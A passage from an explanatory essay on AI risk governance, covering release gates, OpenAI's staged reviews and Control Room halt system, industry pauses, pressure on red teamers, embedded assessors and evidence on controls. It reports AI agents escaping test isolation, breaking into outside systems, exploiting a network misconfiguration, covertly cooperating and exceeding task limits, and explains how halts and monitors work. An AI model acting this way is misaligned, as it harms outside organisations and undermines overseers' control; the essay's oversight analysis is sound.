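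An accountable owner then accepts the remaining risk in writing. The bank gives this job to the head of retail banking, whose budget pays for the refunds, rather than to the engineer who built the assistant. The document records the expected number of false promises (about 12 a day, possibly as many as 27), the unrepaired faults, and the person who will watch the live figures. The acceptance expires after 90 days or at the supplier's next update, whichever comes first. Otherwise, managers could treat approval of one version as approval of the next.

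A tester may also have a worry that no test figures support, such as a sense that the assistant is too eager to please. The bank lets any tester attach an objection to the decision. The owner must answer it in writing, and the tester can take it to the head of risk if the answer is poor. As far as its account shows, OpenAI had no such rule in April 2025, when it launched the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' unease.

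The duty manager can halt the assistant without asking the owner, but both the owner and the head of risk must agree to restart it. An unnecessary halt mostly causes longer phone queues, which the bank can predict fairly well, but it can't predict the effects of leaving an unexplained fault running.

### Thresholds at AI developers

The companies that train the most advanced models have written similar rules on a larger scale. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists what these policies tend to share. Developers commit to halting development if worrying capabilities appear before protections are ready, and to having people inside and outside the company check that they follow the policy. They also say when they will run evaluations and that they intend not to underestimate what a model can do, which matters because a weak test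 can fail to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. Under this policy, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches "High". For a model that reaches "Critical", it must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

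This arrangement makes clear who decides, but it leaves "sufficiently" open to judgement, and the executives who can reject the advice are also responsible for revenue and launch dates. The board committee can correct a bad decision only if it hears about the rejected recommendation before launch.

In August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that an upcoming OpenAI model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that at the same time the company described its safety rules as outdated and began to rewrite them. OpenAI had good reasons to do so, and it was also tightening its research systems. But a company that rewrites a limit as a model approaches it could also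 be loosening the limit because it has become inconvenient. It would be safer to keep the old limit in force until somebody outside the product teams has approved the new one, and to publish both.

Thresholds also have to cover the right activities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its risk assessment to externally deployed models. It covered internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. The UK's AI Security Institute argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during model development, and that progress has outpaced several existing practices. A threshold applied only at public release comes too late for those risks.

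### OpenAI's review before each wider use

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a check before public release would not have covered it.

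OpenAI set out its revised approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes it in detail. OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
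|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for real work outside those environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation to prevent harm, because it doesn't yet trust alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend) to be enough on its own. It restricts what each model can access, runs the work in separate virtual machines and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which is a form of continuous red teaming.

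The review before internal deployment is probably the most important addition. Once employees start using a model for work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays past sessions from its coding assistant, Codex, to see how the model behaves. During internal use, OpenAI monitors all the model's output and looks especially for attempts to send confidential data elsewhere.

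Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and automated attacks, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. Staff also review the warnings that monitoring produced while employees used the model for real work, which provide evidence that a prepared test couldn't. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it may stop training or hold back the release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because new capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

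A safety case connects each test result to a claim. For an isolated training run, the claim might be that the model can't contact anyone outside the company. The evidence would include the layers of isolation and the failed attempts to break out. The company should also list the assumptions behind the claim, such as that the layers don't share a weakness, and what it will do if one proves false. A reviewer can then challenge the reasoning as well as check how much testing was done.

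Two parts of OpenAI's arrangement look weaker than the bank's gate. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions at each stage, which leaves room for decisions it never examines. The newspaper also describes a route for dissent over disclosure, in which any employee can propose making an incident public and the advisory group decides if people disagree. That helps after something has gone wrong, but a tester who objects to a release needs an answer before the release happens.

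### The September pause and the 35-second halt

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training sent questions to an outside chatbot while working on a task that involved searching for information. It did so by exploiting a misconfiguration in the network's system for matching internet names to addresses. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after 2.5 hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while staff investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers.

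Detection and the start of human review were fast. The longest delay came between a person looking at the problem and the job stopping. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's new halt system, which is meant to shorten this delay. The system tracks OpenAI's research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops a research job. Each time a job needs more output from a model, it sends a request to the software that runs the model. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. When the job makes its next request, the software checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. Because the check happens in the software that runs the model, it works even if the researcher who wrote the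 job never gave it a stop function. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

Control Room also "fails closed". If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. A model therefore can't keep running by disabling Control Room. But a fault in Control Room also stops frontier research across the company. After a few expensive false stops, engineers may want to build a way around it.

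The 35 seconds exclude the time a person or program takes to decide to stop the job, and they amount to about 0.4% of September's 2.5 hours. A faster switch would have saved nearly all of those 2.5 hours if staff spent most of them looking for a way to stop the job, but little if they spent most of them deciding what to do. OpenAI has also automated the decision for at least one type of incident. When monitoring detects that a model in isolated research has reached the internet, the job now stops automatically while the system alerts security staff.

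Stopping quickly matters more as jobs grow. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each agent in a job of that size took one action a minute, they would take 1.5 million actions in 2.5 hours, compared with about 6,000 in 35 seconds. Larger jobs also make automatic stops harder to manage. If monitoring raised one false alarm per agent every 10,000 hours, it would stop the job about once an hour. The company would have to reserve automatic stops for clear signals and let people decide on doubtful ones.

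Stopping the model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done. A program it started earlier could keep running on another machine, and nobody can recall data it has already sent. The 35-second figure also covers only research. According to 凤凰网, Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and is expanding to others, while public products have separate arrangements for withdrawal and emergencies. A bank that buys OpenAI's models therefore can't assume that it could get a faulty product withdrawn that quickly.

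### When companies slow themselves down

Unlike a halt system, which stops one job, a pause applies to a whole line of work. OpenAI's September pause was its second in two months. 日本時事新聞 reports that in August the company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest planned model for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

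By early September, Anthropic had made temporary changes to its own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than each company deciding as it goes along, and he thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

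Anthropic went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks and would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research, which aims to make later models more powerful.

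Anthropic's 14-day wait and OpenAI's review before internal deployment both delay when a new model can affect the company's own work. The wait sets a minimum time, but it ends on schedule even if testers are still investigating something, unless somebody has the power to extend it. OpenAI's review sets a standard of evidence but has no guaranteed length, so managers can hurry it. A developer could combine the two by giving testers at least 14 days and requiring them to be satisfied before the model goes into use.

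The longer delay, of six weeks, may do little to postpone the dangers that worry Anthropic. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not from observation, and it excludes other benefits, such as closing a serious security gap during the six weeks. But governments and other companies shouldn't expect the delay to give them much more time to prepare.

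In all these pauses, the company itself judged when to stop and when to resume. OpenAI reacted to incidents and worrying results, while Anthropic chose its November delay without an incident. Outsiders can't predict the next pause from either approach. A company could instead write down a rule, for example that training stops after any unauthorised internet access and resumes only when somebody outside the training team has confirmed the repair. An auditor could then check whether the company had followed it.

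### Pressure on the people who test

Thresholds and pauses depend on bad news reaching the people who decide. Ren and colleagues' interviews with 17 people in China suggest several ways it may fail to reach them. The interviewees were five in-house red teamers, five university researchers, three engineers who also did red teaming, two outsourced testers, a product manager and an outside expert. The researchers recruited them through social networks and participants' referrals, and the interviews averaged 46 minutes.

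Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding can require expensive changes and delay the launch. Ren and colleagues argue that organisations come to treat red teaming as a final check, and then resist results that cast doubt on the system's basic design.

One outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defending blue team win, which would "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". Another had tested a weather-forecasting system. The red team found a way to pause the sensors that fed it and generated fake disaster reports. Managers first thought the fake reports might be useful for promotion on social media, but later they were "furious" and ordered the attacks to stop. The blue team could not repair the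 flaw because it was in the system's architecture.

These accounts are alarming, but they come from only two people, both outsourced testers. A contractor who depends on a client for more work may feel more pressure than an employee, or may be freer to talk about it. An engineer who tested a virtual try-on app gave a milder account, describing a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

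Red teams could also lack the authority to insist on their findings. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and in another the red team was four part-time interns. If only such junior people can object to a release, managers can easily ignore them.

Other organisations tested only enough to satisfy a regulator. An engineer at an online retailer said the company would avoid coming last in the industry on AI safety compliance, but would "aim to be the second least" compliant. The engineer thought that regulators were unlikely to single out the company and that making the product safer would worsen the customer's experience. An expert who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand restricted terms. A chatbot could pass such a test and still give dangerous advice that used none of those terms.

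Testers can also be too close to the people who build the system. A university researcher said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in that training, which makes them less creative and leads them into the developers' "defense trap". Elsewhere, a manager assumed that the engineers would have fixed any attacks already documented online and told testers not to use them, which would prevent the testers from checking whether those attacks still worked.

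The study was small, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part. Interviewees may also have recommended colleagues who thought as they did, and the researchers did not check what interviewees said against managers' accounts or test records. The interviews covered a single country, which has its own rules on AI content. A board would do better to use the interviews as a list of things to check, such as how often the firm has changed a product because of a red team's findings and who can order a test to stop.

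### Bringing testers in early without losing their independence

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development. A tester who joined the bank's project in its first week might point out that the assistant has no reason to discuss refunds, and removing the subject would then take an afternoon. If the tester raised this a week before launch, the bank might have to rewrite the assistant's instructions, retrain staff and repeat its tests, and managers would have a strong motive to call the problem minor.

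But a tester who suggests a defence may not be the best person to attack it. They know which attacks it should stop, so they are likely to try those and miss others. They also may not want to show that their own idea failed. The researcher's comment about the "defense trap" describes the same problem.

The bank can get both benefits by using different people. One tester works with the developers from the start and helps them avoid expensive mistakes. Before the release gate, other testers who have not seen the defences attack the finished system. The bank then gives them the design documents and lets them try again, because a determined attacker might learn the same details and informed testers can find flaws that are hard to see from outside. These testers report to the head of risk, whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. A firm with only two testers could assign each to a different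 product and swap them before release.

This costs more than using one team, and the interviews contain no comparison of how many more faults it would find. It seems worth the extra cost for a system that can move money or reveal private data. For an assistant that only recommends recipes, early testing by one person is probably enough.

### Three lines of responsibility

The bank divides duties in a way that is common in finance. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, calls this the Three Lines Model.

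The operating teams build and run the assistant, so they own its risks and must test it, repair it and stay within the limits. Risk functions, such as compliance, security and risk management, help set those limits and challenge the operating teams' evidence. Internal audit checks whether both groups are doing their jobs, and reports to the board. For the refund fault, the assistant's owner would fix the false promises, the head of risk would decide whether the repair was good enough to restart the assistant, and an internal auditor would later check whether the head of risk had seen the real test results.

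Having the operating team, the risk function and the auditors all review a system is useful only if each group examines it separately. If each missed one serious fault in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss one fault in 1,000. If the risk function and the auditors only read the operating team's test report, all three would miss the same one in ten. The operating team may also become less careful because it expects the others to catch its mistakes.

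These roles also overlap easily. A risk manager who writes the assistant's tests will find it hard to judge later whether they were any good. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles a risk function, but it consists of leaders from across the company. If some of its members also run teams whose models it reviews, they are partly judging their own work. The board's Safety and Security Committee is more independent, but it has to rely on what others tell it and needs people who can check that information.

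### How internal audit could work at an AI developer

An internal audit team at an AI developer would need the power to inspect any system or record, and interview any employee, without first asking the team concerned. Its head should report to a board committee, which should also appoint that person, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them. Otherwise an executive could replace the head over an unwelcome report. The team would also need engineers, since accountants alone couldn't tell whether a computer that was supposed to be isolated actually was.

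The PCAOB's distinction between a control's design and its operation is useful here, and so is its preference for re-performing a control over asking staff about it. Applied to OpenAI's new arrangements, it could lead to tests like these:

| What the company says | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|
| Control Room stops a model within 35 seconds | Order halts of several research jobs without warning and time them, including one halt with Control Room itself switched off |
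| Every model passes a review before employees use it | List the models in the usage records, then look for a dated approval for each |
| Monitoring covers all frontier models | Run a harmless test job that should set off an alert, and see who responds |
| Employees can report incidents | Interview testers without their managers and trace what happened to each report |
| Leadership follows the advisory group's advice | Compare the group's original recommendations with the final decisions |

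The auditor should take the list of models from the usage records, not from the review team, because a model that skipped the review wouldn't be on the review team's list.

Internal audit could uncover the problems that Ren and colleagues describe, such as a manager stopping a successful attack or testing always beginning in the last week. But auditors are employees and may hesitate to embarrass the company, especially if they hold shares in it. An annual audit can also be out of date within weeks if the company keeps changing its models. And the board can ignore the findings without the public learning of them.

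### Outside assessors inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. These assessors see more than other outside testers, who usually get a model to test by a deadline. The assessors can also publish at least some of what they find, unlike internal auditors.

Anthropic's scheme gives its main assessor, METR, more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. METR has criticised the company, calling Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers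 worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that a recent report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's model development caused concern among researchers.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with its own task and terms.

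Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The team will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) allow OpenAI to ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

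Apollo faces a tighter rule on what it learns from employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the type of evidence most likely to expose pressure on testers. For example, an employee may be the only source for a claim that a manager stopped a test, and Apollo could then publish the claim only if OpenAI confirmed it.

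Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public terms for an independent review. Transluce, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. It can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and read their unedited reasoning. It can ask for more access, and will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and must approve the staff. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

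However, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The July break-in came mainly from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not. The restriction may protect trade secrets, but it hides findings from the stage of development in which OpenAI has recently had its most serious problems.

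METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and it can choose what to investigate within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, has a different role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. It could still make the models safer, but it is closer to an operating team's job than an auditor's.

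| Reviewer | Access | Right to publish | Power to redact or restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors, as designed above | Any system, record or employee | None; they report to the board | The company controls any public version |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Yes, without a veto | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and employees | Two public reports | Confidential information, and employees' statements that OpenAI won't confirm |
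| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | A public report on released models only | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Critics of OpenAI's scheme focus on the assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and few employees would want to complain about their manager that way. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

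The disagreement had grown by December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Transluce has also said its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

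Apollo and Transluce can complain in public, which is a strength of the agreements because it lets readers judge how much weight a favourable report deserves. If Apollo finds no sign that models undermined their controls, but saw only one part of one model's training, readers will learn little about the rest. On the announced terms, METR's position at Anthropic is the best of the four in the table for informing the public, though it too depends on the company's continued consent. After the assessors leave, the board could give their unredacted reports to an internal audit team, which could follow up.

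## Evidence that controls reduce harm

Outside assessors can tell the bank's board whether a supplier's controls look sound, but there is much less evidence on whether such controls make customers safer. It helps to grade three claims separately.

| Claim | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Controls find failures | Human testers and automated attackers have found serious faults in many systems | Strong |
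| Repairs lower measured failure rates | Safety training cut harmful content from Phi-3 by 75% in Microsoft's tests, and attacks by GPT-Red helped make GPT-5.6 more resistant | Good, though developers mostly tested their own models |
| Firms with better controls cause less harm | A study of US banks from before generative AI, plus surveys and incident records | Weak |

A firm can find and repair many failures without reducing harm. The retailer might fix 30 faults that customers rarely encounter and miss the one that costs them money. Or its managers might be so pleased with the test results that they let the assistant approve refunds by itself. Research on emergency exercises has a similar gap, since reviews of hospital exercises contain more evidence about follow-up actions than about patients.

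### Losses at 36 US banks

The best study of firms, *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025), compares large US banks, which have to report their operational losses to the Federal Reserve in detail. These are losses from fraud, mistakes, failed systems, legal penalties and similar causes. The study uses 259,408 losses from 36 banking groups between 2010 and 2018. It measures AI use by the share of each group's staff with AI skills, which an earlier team had estimated from online CVs.

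McLemore and Mihov found that banks with a larger share of AI staff lost more money. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a 24% increase in quarterly losses, or about $12 million a quarter for the median bank. Very large losses were also more frequent. The extra losses came from outside fraud, dealings with clients, and system failures. There was no such link for losses from building damage or workplace disputes, where AI should make little difference, so the result probably isn't just due to bad management at banks with many AI staff.

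McLemore and Mihov also had to consider whether banks hired AI staff because they were already losing money. Banks that employed many science and engineering graduates from universities with strong AI research in 2010 later found it easier to recruit AI specialists, for reasons that should have little to do with their losses. When the researchers used only the differences in AI staffing that came from this hiring advantage, banks with more AI staff still had higher losses.

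McLemore and Mihov scored banks on an index of seven measures of how strong and independent their risk management is, such as whether one officer is responsible for risk across the bank. Banks with more AI staff had larger losses, but the difference was smaller among banks with higher scores. They estimate that if a bank's share of AI staff and its index score both rise by one standard deviation, its losses fall by 9% of the average.

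This result is much less secure than the main one. The index covered only 17 of the 36 banks. It ended in 2013, so McLemore and Mihov reused each bank's 2013 score until 2018. A bank that rebuilt its risk department in 2015 would have kept its old score. The comparison based on universities addresses why banks hired AI staff, but not why some had better risk management. The banks with better risk management may also have had more cautious managers or simpler products.

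The study also predates generative AI, and its index measures how a bank organises its risk management, not whether it runs red teams or regression tests. Losses are an imperfect measure of harm. About 70% of total losses were in the "clients, products and business practices" category, often as fines or settlements. A customer's loss may not appear in the figures if the customer never complains.

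McLemore and Mihov found that losses rose about a year after banks expanded their AI staff, with no lasting increase after that. They suggest that the losses came from putting new systems into use, for example connecting them to old software. If generative AI follows the same pattern, controls will matter most soon after a launch.

*Financial Innovation and Risk* (Frame, McLemore and Mihov, 2024) similarly found that banks with more financial patents had higher operational losses, especially where risk management was weak. This supports the idea that good risk management limits losses from new technology, but the two studies are not independent because they share two researchers and use the same kind of data.

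### Incident records and surveys

Public records of AI incidents can't replace this kind of comparison, because they leave out the systems that didn't fail. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the public AI Incident Database. Firms' own monitoring had found only 24 (5%). The rest came to light through users, journalists, researchers, regulators and lawsuits.

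The researchers then used keywords and other recorded details to judge whether each incident showed signs of the controls that three sets of rules call for. Of the incidents that firms detected themselves, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's duty to monitor a system after release, compared with 5.3% of the others.

The scoring method partly explains that gap. The researchers counted how an incident came to light as evidence of monitoring, so incidents found through monitoring were likely to score well. They also warn that the 24 cases may come from better-run firms, and that the database probably misses problems firms found and fixed quietly. Some of the incidents happened years before the EU adopted the Act in 2024. The study measures compliance, so it can't show that firms with monitoring harmed fewer people. The 5% figure is more useful, because it suggests that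 public records consist mostly of failures that firms' own controls missed.

The Ponemon Institute carried out IBM's 2026 study of data breaches at 602 organisations. The study found that 68% of breached organisations had no AI governance policy, and 92% of those with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls (*Governing at Machine Speed*, 2026). These figures are largely self-reported, and IBM sells security and AI governance products.

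Even if every answer was accurate, the 68% needs to be compared with the share of organisations without a breach that lacked a policy. If that share was also 68%, policies would make no visible difference. If it was only 30%, policies would look valuable, though firms that write them may also spend more on security, which could explain the difference. The 92% is more persuasive because weak access controls give attackers a direct way in, but it needs the same comparison.

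EY's 2026 AI Risk and Governance Survey covers AI governance, the risks of AI agents and cybersecurity. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents the survey as a guide to closing a "confidence gap". EY sells assurance, technology-risk and cybersecurity services, so it benefits if readers decide that their governance needs work. That doesn't make the answers wrong, but respondents to a survey of this kind describe their own organisations, and their confidence in a control is poor evidence that it works.

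Yes-or-no questions also lose a lot of detail. American Banker's headline figure, that 72% of banks lack AI kill switches and failure reporting, treats a kill switch as something a bank either has or doesn't. Meghji, who is quoted in the article, points out that switching off an AI system while it is processing payments, without a replacement, is itself an incident. Meghji recommends a series of steps, from slowing the system down to adding human review, before stopping it. A bank with one crude switch would look better in the survey than a bank that can restrict its AI in three ways but cannot stop it completely, but might not be safer.

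### A case study in the Journal of Operational Risk

A case study can examine how controls work in detail, which a survey usually can't. *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, in the Journal of Operational Risk, draws on a case study of a global systemically important bank, one so large that its failure could damage the financial system. Its six proposed pillars of governance, based partly on COSO's framework, include continuous supervision of the AI and prompt records that an auditor can check.

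The study measured the effect of the governance in a pilot on 100 excerpts from public documents about financial risk. With the governance in place, the rate of hallucinations (invented content) fell from 14.2% to 3.1%, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. The pilot used a fixed version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so a change in the model can't explain the improvement. A current model would probably start from a different rate.

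The result supports the claim that repairs and checks lower measured failure rates. It doesn't show that the bank lost less money or treated customers better. The 14.2% also can't be a share of the 100 excerpts, because that would be a whole number. Readers need to know whether it refers to sentences, claims or repeated answers before comparing it with other results.

A single case can show that a large bank could put such controls in place, how they fit together and what the obstacles were, mainly old computer systems in this case. It can't show what would have happened there without the controls, or whether a smaller bank would get the same benefit. A firm that adopts six pillars at once also can't tell which of them produced any benefit.

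### Why the safer firm can look worse

Comparing firms by their incident counts has another problem, because good controls also find more incidents. If firm A has 20 incidents in a year and detects 80% of them, while firm B has 40 and detects 20%, firm A will record 16 incidents and firm B will record 8.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 20 | 40 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
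| Incidents counted | 16 | 8 |

Firm B looks twice as safe even though it had twice as many incidents. Incident counts can also mislead when a firm compares its own results over time. If firm B improves its monitoring until it detects 80% of incidents, and repairs enough faults to halve them from 40 to 20, its count will rise from 8 to 16. A board that judged the new controls by that count would think they had made things worse.

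Industry-wide incident totals are just as hard to interpret. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites Stanford's count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up about 55% from 233 the year before. Wider use of AI and closer attention from journalists could raise the count even if each system became safer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that organisations define, monitor and report incidents differently, so two counts may not cover the same kind of event.

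This problem probably affects bank losses less, since missing money tends to show up in the accounts and Federal Reserve staff check the reports. If banks with weak risk management did overlook some of their losses, McLemore and Mihov would have underestimated the benefit of good risk management.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access, and disclosed three cases of a model getting into another organisation's systems without permission. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a group of transcripts. Anthropic staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth case, from January.

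The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is more reassuring than the first search, but the staff who designed the scan already knew about the four cases. The test would have been harder if someone else had hidden a few invented cases among the transcripts.

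All four cases came from tests by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In auditors' terms, the isolation failed in operation. Trying to reach an outside website from the test environment before the tests began would probably have revealed the error.

The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test's design was flawed because the institute deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since changed the practice.

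OpenAI's models had also got around their isolation in July and reached Hugging Face. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes later revelations that the agents had communicated and worked together beforehand. Members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened.

People disagree about how much of this to blame on the test environments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of a configuration error, not of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. The error explains how the models could reach real systems. It may also explain some of what they did there, since they had been told that everything was simulated. But the UK institute's test was not misconfigured, and Mythos 5 still exceeded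 its limits in about a fifth of runs. It is safest for a firm to assume that it needs both better isolation and better-behaved models.

Anthropic and the UK institute ran their tests on models without the safeguards against cyberattacks that released models have. This lets testers find out what a model can do, but it removes a layer of protection. The tests were themselves controls, so any estimate of the harm that controls prevent should subtract the harm that testing causes.

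The disclosures are a poor guide to which developer is safest, because one that never searched its transcripts may have nothing to disclose.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the recent incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, some about the models and others about controls. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about.

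*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. METR based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. It thought the report's evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

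A finding of low risk can therefore be correct even if the controls are poor. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan in secret won't do so, even if nobody is watching. As models become more capable, developers can no longer rely on those limitations and have to depend more on controls that METR found less convincing.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions before publishing.

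METR has reached similar verdicts on the part of Anthropic's reports about AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. That evidence included a staff survey with too few people and too few answer options, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no in its summary. In November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

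METR saw extensive private data for the November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

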